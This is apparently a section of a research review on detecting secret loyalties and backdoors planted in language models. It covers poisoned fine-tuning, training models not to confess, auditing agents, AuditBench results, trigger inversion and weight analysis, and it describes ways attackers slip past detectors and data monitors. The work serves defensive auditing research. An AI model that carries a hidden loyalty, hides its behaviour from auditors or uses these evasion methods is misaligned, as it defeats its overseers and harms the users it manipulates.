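They ran two kinds of audit at each level. The static audit used fixed prompts and five techniques: a direct question, a prefill that starts the model's answer, a prefill that starts a private planning note, plain text completion, and letting the model write the user's turns as well as its own. Each combination of model, level and technique got 30 completions. In the second audit, Petri held 20 whole conversations with each model at each level, working from instructions that contained whatever information that level allowed.

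A static answer counted as a detection only if it named A, tied the loyalty to users with extreme views, and encouraged extreme acts or described encouraging them. The standard is strict because language models often produce false secrets when an auditor presses them for a confession. The judge model flagged candidate answers, and a human reviewed every flag.

### No static detections without the name

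| Model | Levels 1–3 | Level 4 (name) | Level 5 (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 of 450 | 7 of 150 | 7 of 150 |
| 7B | 0 of 450 | 5 of 150 | 20 of 150 |
| 7B, positive-only | 0 of 450 | 8 of 150 | 10 of 150 |
| 32B | 0 of 450 | 9 of 150 | 25 of 150 |
| Three untrained Qwen models | 0 of 1,350 | 0 of 450 | 0 of 450 |

No static technique exposed the loyalty at the first three levels. The failure at level 3 is surprising because those auditors knew exactly what kind of user to ask about. Once the auditor knew A's name, detection was possible but rare, at 0 to 17% of completions depending on the model and technique.

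The direct question did best at level 4, with 13 hits in 120 completions, while the two kinds of prefill had one hit in 240 between them. In an earlier round with only 10 completions per combination, the direct question never worked and model-written user turns did best, so I give the later order some weight only because its sample is larger. Across all models and levels, the published rates add up to 103 detections, but Lamerton and Roger report confirming only 71 of 106 flags. If the rates include unconfirmed flags, there were fewer real detections than the rates suggest.

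With samples this small, differences between techniques can easily be noise. Even 0 of 30 is compatible, by the zero-hit bound at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 9.5%. The earlier round used ten questions per combination, so the 30 completions may be ten questions asked three times each. If so, and if a question that fails once tends to keep failing, the evidence is closer to ten trials and the limit rises to about 26%. Pooling the five techniques gives 0 of 150 at each level, which puts the limit on their average rate just below 2% if the completions are independent.

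These are also rates per completion, and an auditor may need only one true disclosure. At level 4, the full set of 150 completions exposed each of the four models at least five times and never implicated an untrained one, so the results are better than they look. But the judge and the reviewers knew the right answer. A real auditor who had only A's name would be looking for five to nine true disclosures among 150 transcripts, without an answer key to tell them from any invented ones.

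### Whole conversations

Petri's judge scored each conversation on several scales, including how concerning it was and whether the model had facilitated terrorism. At levels 1 to 4, the trained 7B and 32B models scored about the same as their untrained counterparts, and a clear gap opened only at level 5. The scores for the 1.5B models were too noisy to compare. In the earlier round, the untrained models scored at least as badly as the trained ones at levels 1 and 2, so an auditor who compared them could have concluded that the tampered model was safer. Lamerton and Roger suggest that the examples of holding back had made the trained models more benign in general.

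Human labels from level 5 also show that a model with no loyalty to A can give loyal-looking answers. The untrained 1.5B model did so in 70% of its conversations, compared with 40% for the trained 1.5B model. The other trained models gave loyal answers in 50% (7B), 40% (32B) and 70% (positive-only) of conversations, with 20 conversations per trained model. Weak models often go along with extreme requests, whoever benefits.

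If those two rates were accurate, a single conversation without a loyal-looking answer would double the odds that the small model had been tampered with, because (1 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.7) = 2. A prior of 10% would rise to 18%. Twenty conversations are too few to trust the difference, but they do show that a high rate of loyal-looking answers from a model this small is no evidence of loyalty.

Some misses also happened because the behaviour didn't appear. The main models showed the loyalty in about 70% of test conversations but mostly in only 40 to 50% of Petri's, even though Petri had both the name and the condition. The users Petri role-played differed from those in the training data, and the loyalty did not always carry over to them.

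The gap was much wider in three more 7B models, which Lamerton and Roger trained on ordinary chats mixed with 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% poisoned examples. These models activated in 56 to 65% of test conversations. In 300 Petri conversations across all five levels, they activated three times, all at level 5 and all in the 6.25% model. With the other two models, an auditor who knew everything about the loyalty set up the right scene 20 times and saw no activation.

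Such a null result is partly correct, because the behaviour was absent from those conversations and might also be rare with real users. But it would be wrong to conclude that the model has no secret loyalty, because a conversation closer to the training data would usually trigger it. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with more resources and better data could make the behaviour more reliable, so its unreliability in these models is little reassurance.

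### Why the name helped more than the condition

Level 4 had an advantage over level 3 only in the static audits, and the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The information missing at level 4 is probably easier to guess. In one successful exchange, the auditor told the 32B model that A was its target and asked what activated its loyalty. The model offered to help with drastic action on A's behalf, then wrote the user's next turn as a request for concrete plans, which supplied the missing condition. At level 3 the model would have had to pick the right name from among all public figures, and it had been trained to refuse when the name was wrong.

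The positive-only model fits this explanation. Extreme requests directed against A triggered it twice as often as extreme requests on behalf of other politicians, so A's name accounted for much of the effect.

The same asymmetry affects how many conversations a systematic search needs. Lamerton and Roger propose that an auditor could list possible principals and conditions, test every pair, and compare how often the model activates. They suggest about 20 Petri conversations per pair. With 200 politicians and 10 conditions, for example, the search would take 40,000 conversations. An auditor who knew the condition would need 4,000, while one who knew the politician would need 200.

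They consider a brute-force search prohibitively expensive even for moderately broad lists, and recommend starting with the principals that a threat assessment makes most plausible. A large developer might well afford 40,000 automated conversations, but false alarms would then become a problem. If a clean model gave loyal-looking answers in 20% of such conversations, about 64 of the 2,000 pairs would by chance show at least 8 in 20, the rate the trained 32B model showed at level 5. The auditor would have to retest all of them. The search also fails if the true condition isn't on the list.

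### Other politicians as controls

An auditor who suspects a loyalty to A can repeat an extreme request with another politician's name. A model that is merely too compliant should help both. Lamerton and Roger tried this on the 7B model with four alternative politicians, at level 5 and with 20 Petri conversations per name. Three of the four judge scores separated A from the others. The static techniques also produced more detections for A (18% of 50 completions) than for the alternatives (4 to 8%), although the confidence intervals overlap. At level 4, Petri elicited the behaviour too rarely for the comparison to work. An auditor can therefore use the comparison to confirm a detailed suspicion, but could not have used it to form one in this study.

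Entries from a July 2026 hackathon on secret loyalties show why such controls matter. Alamerton, in *sl-organism-a-7b*, released a fine-tuned 7B Qwen model without saying what its behaviour was. In the audit described in *A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI*, the model answered direct questions only with denials. When given identical business scenarios with different company names, it gave softer advice for the target company than for the comparison company. But the original Qwen model was not given the same test, so we can't tell whether the fine-tuning caused the difference.

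bookxd (2026), in *quillory-r2_rep*, measured how large such an accidental difference can be. The test models recommended software from six fictional vendors. In a model with no loyalty, adding one clause that hinted at a vendor's advertised strength raised that vendor's share of recommendations by up to 41.5 percentage points. One of three training runs without a conditional loyalty also produced a statistically significant sign of one. A good control therefore changes a single detail of the prompt and compares the suspect with a model that had matching training but no loyalty.

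The same experiments showed that the usual comparison, between prompts that meet the condition and neutral prompts, can miss a conditional loyalty. Some models changed their recommendations mainly when the user plainly failed to meet the condition. The usual comparison found a conditional loyalty in one of four training set-ups, while adding prompts that fail the condition found it in all four.

### Other auditors and other models

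*Constitutional AI Widens Narrow Secret Loyalty of LLMs* reports an outside re-run of the static audits on the 1.5B political model. The re-run again found nothing at levels 1 to 3, both in the original model and after further training had widened the ways it helped its principal. Detection in the original model was 10% at level 4 and 17% at level 5, against 4.7% at both levels in the first study. Some of those extra detections may be false positives, because the re-run relied on a judge model and had no untrained Qwen for comparison.

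Other small models with narrow loyalties have been easier to detect. In *Secret-loyalty model organisms*, xero91 trained ten 1.5B Qwen models to slant their answers on one topic in favour of a state, company, leader or ideology. The best black-box detection rate for each model ranged from 20% to 80%. These rates are all multiples of 20%, which suggests very few attempts per model, and using only the best result for each model overstates the audit's success. Even if the true rates are much lower, these results are a reason not to treat the near-zero rates for the political models as typical of every narrow loyalty.

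### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger got their most encouraging result by looking at the training data. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, to rate conversations from the three diluted mixes on a scale of 1 to 5 for how concerning each was as training data. The instructions did not mention politics or loyalty.

| Poisoned share of the training data | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned conversations among them |
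|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Each mix produced two false alarms, while the number of poisoned conversations caught fell along with their share of the data. We would expect this pattern from a monitor with a steady false-positive rate, but the counts are tiny. One correct flag out of three is compatible with a true precision from 6% to 79%.

In an early description of the test, the monitor read 100 random conversations from each mix and gave its top rating to roughly 40% of the poisoned conversations and 2% of the others. If those rates held for a training set of a million conversations, of which 1,000 were poisoned, the monitor would flag about 400 poisoned conversations and 20,000 ordinary ones. A reviewer would then need to read about 50 flagged conversations to find a poisoned one. That is tedious but feasible, and one clear example of a model helping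 with political violence would justify a full investigation.

Data monitoring doesn't require anyone to trigger the behaviour. The complexity of the loyalty also helps, because a complex loyalty takes more poisoned examples to instil. Lamerton and Roger's fixed-phrase backdoor took hold with less than a fiftieth as many, which would leave a monitor much less to find. The poisoned conversations in this study were also blatant. Other research suggests that attackers can craft data that passes on a trait without visibly containing it, and Lamerton and Roger warn that this could defeat the monitor entirely. An outside auditor without the training data can't use the method.

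### White-box tests still to be done

Lamerton and Roger conclude that data monitoring and white-box audits are probably both needed alongside black-box techniques. Their study directly supports the need for data monitoring, but it includes no white-box tests. There seem to be no published white-box audits of these models. Alfie Lamerton and Joe Kwon's MATS outline of a research programme on secret loyalties lists white-box audits among its planned projects.

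The closest substitute is 2vane's *LoyalLens*, which trained look-alikes from the same 1.5B Qwen family with loyalties to fictional principals. A linear probe perfectly separated a loyal model from a twin whose training data differed by only about 120 words or word fragments, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. But a probe for one principal did not work for another, and a real auditor would rarely have such a twin.

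An auditor is more likely to have the original Qwen model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared backdoored models with the models they came from. The best method, which analyses the change in the weights, ranked a word naming the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Comparisons of outputs and activations often failed when training had penalised changes on ordinary inputs. The political models also stay very close to the original on ordinary chats, so comparing weights may work better for them too. That is a guess until someone tries it, especially since Szablewski and colleagues found that the training method strongly affects what white-box tools can detect.

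## Automated audits across many planted behaviours

Lamerton and Roger studied variants of a single loyalty. To compare auditing tools more generally, researchers need many planted behaviours and many attempts at finding each one. Human auditors can't make that many attempts, because there are too few experts and a team that has learned what a model was hiding can't repeat the audit without that knowledge. An AI agent can start from scratch as often as the researchers like.

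### Anthropic's three agents

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) presents three such agents. The first, an investigator, tries to find the hidden objective of the model that exploits reward-model biases. The agent can chat with the model, search its training data and look at its internal features. In one run, the features suggested that the model recommends bottled water too often. The agent asked for advice on a trip to Switzerland, and the model told it to pack bottled water.

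A single investigator found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to stick with an early idea, so Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If runs were independent, four would include at least one success about 43% of the time. The many parallel runs could have done no better than that because they shared blind spots or because the wrong findings were chosen when combining them. Anthropic found that the internal features and the training-data search were key to success, so neither figure is a black-box rate. Anthropic also developed the agent on this task, which may have inflated both figures.

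The second agent receives a description of one behaviour and writes a test for it. In 88% of runs it distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel without being told what to look for. By Anthropic's count it elicited 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person then had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

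### The AuditBench models

AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, has far more targets. Each of its 56 models is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant and has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, show in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular settings. One model slips messages about AI welfare into its output only when the task appears to be writing training data for other models, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

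In work reported in March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each of fourteen behaviours in two ways, using either example conversations that show the behaviour or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, at two strengths. The weaker training gives the model evasive answers to imitate, and the stronger training also penalises confessions. These combinations make 56 models. Before the training against confession, models taught from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models taught from conversations on about 9%. The stronger training reduced both rates to about 2% or less.

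After answering, some models in that first release went on to invent a reply from the user. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered this when they had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours that nobody had planted. About a fifth of the transcripts contained it. They traced the fault to errors in the data for the stronger training, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. The success rates below come from the repeated experiments. The scan was also a small success for automated auditing, because it found a real flaw that the models' makers hadn't known about.

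The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then submits up to ten guesses. A judge model decides whether any of them correctly describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
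|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries and transcripts of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Prefills, model-written user turns or text completion, with prompts the agent wrote itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same techniques, with many prompts written by a helper model: | |
| – text completion | 58.0% |
| – model-written user turns | 53.2% |
| – prefills | 51.6% |

The techniques helped the agent a great deal when a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, but not when the agent wrote its own. Some of that gain may come from the number of prompts. The 25,000-token limit doesn't count what the tools return, so an agent with a second model could see many more of the audited model's outputs within the same limit.

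Petri's low score is weak evidence of what it can do with good instructions. Sheshadri and colleagues used its 106 standard scenarios, many of which give the model a chance to commit serious sabotage, but few of the planted behaviours involve sabotage. Petri still helped with some of the behaviours. In 41 of 64 runs with Petri's transcripts, the agent identified the models that defer to users who are wrong, compared with 17 of 64 with chat alone. Petri's transcripts did not help with the models that withhold information to protect animals, which the agent identified in 37 runs with the transcripts and 60 with chat alone.

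With chat alone, results for individual behaviours vary just as much around the average. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the agent reliably finds flattery or self-promotion, which it sees in nearly every reply, but often fails to trigger behaviours such as the loyalty to Russia. More runs of the same agent would probably do little to reveal behaviours of that second kind.

### Easy and hard targets

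The agent's success depended as much on how the researchers had trained the model as on which tool the agent had. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and in 22.2% of runs on models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

The results show the same split with the best tool, text completion with a helper model. The agent reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups taught from documents, but its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the two groups taught from conversations. Text completion suits models taught from documents because those documents were raw text about the planted behaviour. It might not reveal behaviours planted in other ways as easily.

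White-box tools helped only on the easiest group, where the five that Sheshadri and colleagues tried averaged 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone. One of the five, which steers the model towards honesty, scored about 11 points below chat alone, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and steering with a direction derived from prefills did best, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little. White-box tools made no real difference for models taught from conversations with the weaker concealment. On both groups with the stronger concealment, the agent scored three to four points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone.

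On the hardest group, nine of the twelve added tools scored below chat alone, and the best beat it by only 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group most resembles a model whose flaw nobody planted, or one that a skilled attacker has tampered with, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on all of them.

These scores compare particular tools, so they don't show that access to the weights is worth less than good prompts. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle tools each gave the agent a fixed report on the model's activations for 50 general questions. The agent couldn't choose other questions, but it could give the prompt-writing helper a hint and ask for a new batch of prompts. An auditor who could inspect the model's internals while pursuing a specific suspicion might do better than this agent.

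### A behaviour found inside the model, and one missed there

One AuditBench model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation. When the model had learned this from documents and had the weaker concealment, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's report listed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, although none of the 50 questions was designed with this behaviour in mind. These features led the agent to ask about AI policy until it found that the model objected specifically to AI regulation.

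Advocates of white-box auditing hope for results like this, because the activations pointed to a topic the agent had no other reason to raise. But black-box tools did better on the same model. Text completion and prefills, each with a helper, succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, and activation oracles succeeded in 14. This model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to tune their tools, so the autoencoder's result may somewhat overstate how well it works.

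Chat alone rarely exposed the model that gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and none of the white-box tools helped. When a helper set up varied conversations and the model wrote the user's turns, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations, both with the weaker concealment. The invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated users from different AI companies.

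The white-box tools probably failed here because of the questions. If none of the 50 came from someone at Anthropic, the internal states behind the favouritism may never have been active while the tools were recording. Tools that read activations can work without the behaviour appearing in the output, but only if the input activates the relevant states.

### Evidence that the agent didn't use

Several tools produced good evidence but did not raise the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To measure it, they also ran each tool without the agent and had a judge model, which was told the planted behaviour, decide whether each output pointed towards it. This set-up accounts for part of the gap, because a clue is much easier to recognise when the answer is given.

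The agent never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it, though the tool was useful. Text completion with a helper reliably brought out some behaviours in the document-taught models, but the agent without a helper succeeded on those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. When the agent used prefills, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

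Other tools drew the agent away from lines of questioning that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries sent the model about a third as many test messages as agents with only chat did. Half of the agents with summaries used their messages to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

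At other times the agent had the right evidence but misread it. One model grows steadily more excited as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent reported it as sycophancy.

Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a better auditor would presumably make fewer of these mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. The AuditBench rates are therefore more useful for comparing tools than for estimating the limit of what automated auditors can find. A real audit could fail in the same way, with the auditor reporting a null result when the transcripts already contain the evidence.

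### No clean models to accuse

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues told the agent that a specific flaw was there. They also asked it for close to ten candidates where the evidence allowed, and advised it not to delete the less certain ones. An auditor of a released model has the harder job of deciding whether there is anything to find.

These success rates therefore cannot serve as the sensitivity in the formula for a null result. An AuditBench run almost never ends with nothing found. It ends with a list of suspicions, which are all wrong in a failed run and may include nine wrong ones and one right one in a successful run. The agent would probably also submit a list if it audited an unmodified Llama under the same instructions. Without such runs, the false-positive rate is unknown, and so is how often ten guesses about a clean model would include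 a given behaviour, such as flattery, by chance.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did include clean models. They trained five pairs of 8-billion-parameter models. One model in each pair has a flaw, such as leaving out obvious dangers, that appears only when its instructions suggest that nobody will review the answers. The other model is clean. They then tried five kinds of prefill and five prompts that cast the model as another character, and collected 100 answers per technique from each model. A judge found signs of the flaw about as often in the clean models as in the flawed ones.

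Here sensitivity equals the false-positive rate, so suspicious answers are as common in the clean model as in the flawed one. An auditor who had only the flawed model might have counted such answers as a success. Comparison with its clean counterpart shows that they carry no information about whether a model is flawed, and their absence wouldn't either.

Kane and colleagues used training access to tell the models apart. They fine-tuned both on blatant examples of the suspected flaw, but let only a small, random share of the trainable parameters change. A model that already has the flaw needs little change to show it openly, so it learns faster than its clean partner. This difference doesn't appear if too few parameters can change, because neither model learns anything, or if all of them can, because both learn equally well. For most of the flaws, a share between 3% and 10% separated the pairs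 best.

The same method separated seven AuditBench models (smaller versions, based on Qwen3-14B) from the original Qwen, even though the examples were only related to the planted behaviour. For the model with planted scepticism of AI regulation, the examples were dismissals of internal safety checks and calls for the rapid release of powerful systems. Kane and colleagues chose these seven models because they showed their behaviours clearly, which may have made the task easier.

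Kane and colleagues also tested a released model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Fine-tuning 5% of the adjustable parameters produced this behaviour at 64% of the level reached with unrestricted fine-tuning. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had failed to find in the model. An auditor can use the method without knowing the trigger, but must first suspect a particular behaviour. They have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

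### Two black-box detectors that worked

Two studies from August 2026 report much better results using only model outputs. In both, the researchers trained the backdoors themselves, and both methods depend on features of those backdoors.

In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) tested six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. They sent each model an ordinary message, such as a request for a joke, and then sent each answer back as the next message, for up to ten steps. Using 20 opening messages, the loop set off a backdoor in five of the six models. Repeating the same opening message ten times worked on only one model, and only with a message about lost credentials, which was already close to the trigger. A full test takes at most 200 queries, and the auditor needs no reference model and no guess about the trigger.

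A single opening message succeeded only 19.2% of the time, but an auditor needs just one success per model. Trying more messages also raises the chance of a false alarm. The clean version of Llama-3.2 set off the detector twice, once because it mentioned surveillance cameras in an answer about image recognition. The backdoored Llama set it off only once, also in the surveillance category, so that detection could be another accidental word match.

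The loop flagged five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones, counted by model. If those rates held in general, a null result would lower a 10% prior probability of a backdoor to 2.2%, or to 4.3% if the Llama detection was accidental. Such a null result would be far more informative than any from the political models, but six models of each kind are too few to estimate the rates precisely. Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and removed both false alarms, but Hasan and Hossain found this after seeing the results, so the four-step limit needs to be tested on new models.

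The loop works because an answer sent back as a message appears where the user normally writes, so the model starts writing what a user would write. In the fine-tuning data, 80% of user messages were triggers, so the model tends to write one eventually and then respond to it. Relying on this mechanism also limits the loop. One chain that began with a question about Python drifted into vague offers of help, produced a request for database credentials at the eighth step, and set off the backdoor at the ninth. Having the model write the user's turn exploits the same kind of leak.

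Hasan and Hossain put realistic poisoning rates at 1 to 3% but tested none in that range. With so few triggers in the data, the model would be much less likely to write one. Their backdoored models also output the name of an attack category, which a word search can find. Recognising the political model's encouragement of an extreme act would take a judge who understands the conversation. The loop missed the backdoored Gemma-3 completely, and Hasan and Hossain could only guess why. They also don't expect it to catch backdoors that need several triggers in different parts of a prompt.

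Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, examined language models that classify texts, for example as positive or negative film reviews, and add a one-sentence summary. A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's chosen label whenever the trigger is present. If the attacker has trained only the label, the summary tends to stop reflecting the text. Their detector measures how much the summary's wording overlaps with the input. The auditor has 256 clean examples in total, and the detector flags an input if its overlap is unusually low compared with the clean examples that received the same label.

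The tests covered two 7-billion-parameter models, five datasets and four types of backdoor, with the detector set to flag no more than about 5% of clean inputs. In 37 of the 40 combinations, fewer than 2% of triggered inputs got the attacker's label and passed the check. The clear exception was Qwen on news articles with a trigger sentence designed to blend in, where half did. The same kind of attack on Mistral almost always failed, so the weakness seems to lie in the explanations this Qwen model generates.

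The detector screens inputs while the model is in use, as the defender does in Christiano and colleagues' game. Its high success rate therefore does not make a null result from a pre-release audit more convincing.

An attacker can also train the model's explanations. When Liu and Zou did this with Qwen on the news articles, between 69% and 92% of triggered inputs got past the detector, even when it was set loosely enough to flag 10% of clean inputs. They added a second check, which takes up to 12 queries per input. In it, the model quotes its evidence and then classifies the quotes alone, the text without them, and separate parts of the text. Between 46% and 63% of triggered inputs still got through, partly because the compromised model was evaluating its own evidence.

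## Recovering a trigger or spotting tampering from the weights

An auditor who has a model's weights can look for a backdoor without guessing what to say to the model. They can check the weights for signs of tampering, or use them to search for an input that switches the hidden behaviour on. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded teams to develop both approaches in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020 and called backdoors "trojans". The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that the programme concentrated on finished models because organisations often get their models from someone else and can't inspect the training.

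### How the two methods work

To classify a model from its weights, an auditor needs examples of clean and tampered models. A typical procedure has four steps:

1. Train many models of the same type as the suspect, and plant backdoors in half of them.
2. Summarise each model in a short list of numbers, such as the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of the weights in each layer.
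3. Train a simple classifier to separate the clean models from the tampered ones using these numbers.
4. Run the suspect's numbers through the classifier.

The test is fast because it doesn't run the suspect model on any text. But the classifier can detect only backdoors that change the weights in much the same way as the auditor's own backdoors, and few auditors could afford to train a hundred large language models for comparison.

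The other method, trigger inversion, works backwards from the behaviour. Suppose the suspect labels film reviews as positive or negative. The auditor collects negative reviews and looks for a string t that makes the model call them positive, by minimising

L(t) = average over the reviews x of −log P(positive | x + t)

Here x + t is a review with the string added, and P is the probability the model gives to the label "positive". With the weights, the auditor can calculate which small changes to t would lower L the most, make them, and repeat. These changes apply to the numerical vectors that represent words, so the auditor has to convert the result back to real words at the end. The auditor then does the same for the other label, and flags the model if some short string flips nearly every review.

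A model that writes free text is harder to search because it has no short list of labels to try. The auditor has to know what output to aim for or try a very large number of outputs.

TrojAI compared weight analysis and trigger inversion in successive competitive rounds, with models that grew larger over time. Weight analysis did best on small models for which the teams had reference sets. In large, complex models, the statistical traces of a backdoor became too faint to be useful. Trigger inversion needed far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially in the later rounds. Methods that worked on images often failed on language and took a lot of work to adapt.

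In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) studied how well both kinds of detector work when the backdoors change. As a baseline, they ran three detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's ninth round, half of them backdoored. The last column gives the value of the formula for a null result.

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models passed | Chance left from a prior of 10% |
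|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO (trigger inversion) | 81% | 96% | 2.2% |
| DBS (trigger inversion) | 69% | 83% | 4.0% |
| Classifier using weight statistics | 69% | 100% | 3.3% |

A null result from any of these detectors would be good evidence that a model like those in the test has no backdoor. But the tested models are small classifiers with triggers that flip a label, so the results don't show how well the detectors would work on a chat model with a secret loyalty.

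### Triggers nobody planted

Models can also acquire triggers by accident. If nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this shortcut as they would a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans and report that models often develop them.

Because models can have natural trojans, finding a string that flips every answer reveals a real weakness but doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model. That distinction matters to an auditor investigating sabotage, though it may not matter to a company deciding whether to use the model.

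Trigger inversion searches for any string that works as a trigger, whatever its origin, so finding none is evidence against both natural and planted triggers of that form. A null result from a classifier trained only on planted backdoors does not provide comparable evidence against natural ones.

### When the planting conditions change

Yan and colleagues next trained their own backdoored models. They varied how intensely each model learned from the poisoned examples, and compared the results across two datasets, three types of trigger and three detectors. Both gentler and more intense training than usual made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18 comparisons. In the worst case, the weight classifier went from flagging every backdoored model to flagging none.

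The failures had different causes. In the case examined most closely, gentle training left the loss L at the true trigger at about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after ordinary training, so a search that reached the trigger would probably not have recognised it. After intense training, only the exact trigger worked, and strings close to it gave the search almost no information about which way to move. Intense training also changed the weights so much that they no longer resembled the tampered examples the classifier had learned from.

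A detector could fail even under ordinary training conditions. PICCOLO, which had caught 81% of the backdoored TrojAI models, found almost none of the ordinary backdoors in models trained on one of the two datasets. These experiments all used one small model, RoBERTa-base, so the size of the effect may differ in other models. The general problem is consistent with Pichler and colleagues' proof that every working detector must assume something about the adversary. An auditor who quotes a detection rate should therefore also report how the backdoors were trained into the test models.

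### Searching a large language model for its trigger

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how much an auditor can still do. They released about 800 backdoored models, based on six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger is present, a model may stop refusing harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, turn very negative in tone, or disparage one person. For every set-up, they also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

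The auditor in this study has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or trusted reference model and doesn't know whether the model is backdoored. The study uses the clean models only to check the methods.

Three gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger. The basic version looked for five tokens that would make the model begin its answer by agreeing. Another also pushed the model's activations away from a direction associated with refusal. The searches kept finding generic jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. A planted trigger does this too, but so do many other strings, and the gradient leads to whichever is easiest to reach.

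Hughes and colleagues did better with a much cruder method. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary to about 150 test prompts, then ranked the tokens by how often the feared behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, one trigger made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests. The matched clean models had no comparable outlier.

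The auditor had a lot of help, though, because Hughes and colleagues had added the real trigger to the pool and put every candidate in the position the trigger had occupied in training. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random pool of 24,000 would contain any particular token less than one time in five. An auditor could instead test the whole vocabulary, which would take about 19 million answers for each position. For a two-token trigger, there would be about 16 billion pairs to test.

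The ranking also uses only the model's outputs. An auditor with black-box access and permission to send millions of queries could produce it, so its success is not evidence that access to the weights helps.

Half of the triggers didn't rank first, partly because some of the backdoors hardly worked. In Qwen3-4B, even the strongest backdoor against refusals raised compliance with harmful requests only from 13% to 22%, and one trigger ranked 345th. In other cases, jailbreaks ranked above the trigger. Ranking first could also mean little. When Qwen3-4B acted as a safety classifier, 97% of the random candidates made it call harmful prompts safe, so the real trigger hardly stood out.

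Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. It may well be unfit for use, but poor safety training could produce the same weakness without any tampering. They also found that backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, differed by up to 10% from the matched clean models' scores. This difference is hard to use in their scenario because the auditor has no clean model to compare with.

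A null result from the ranking is unusually clear. If a token makes the model misbehave 80% of the time, 150 prompts are more than enough to reveal it. So if no token stands out, and random tokens rarely trigger the feared behaviour, the auditor can almost certainly rule out that any tested token reliably triggers it from the tested position. The model could still have other kinds of trigger.

### What the weights added

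The weights helped Hughes and colleagues to tell planted triggers from jailbreaks. They started with a measure, B, of how strongly the model's activations point in the direction associated with refusal. B depends on the model's parameters, θ (theta), and on the input, x. They then calculated

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

M describes how a small change to the input alters the influence of each parameter on refusal. Because it is a second derivative, they call the method curvature analysis. Its largest singular value, σ₁ (sigma), gives the greatest effect that any small input change of a fixed size can have. For each candidate trigger c, they compared

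ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

When a model refuses a request, σ₁ is large because the refusal depends heavily on the parameters in question. A planted trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, and σ₁ falls. Most generic jailbreaks produced compliance without such a large fall. Hughes and colleagues shortlisted candidates that brought out the behaviour at least 30% of the time, then kept those with ρ of at most 0.80. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

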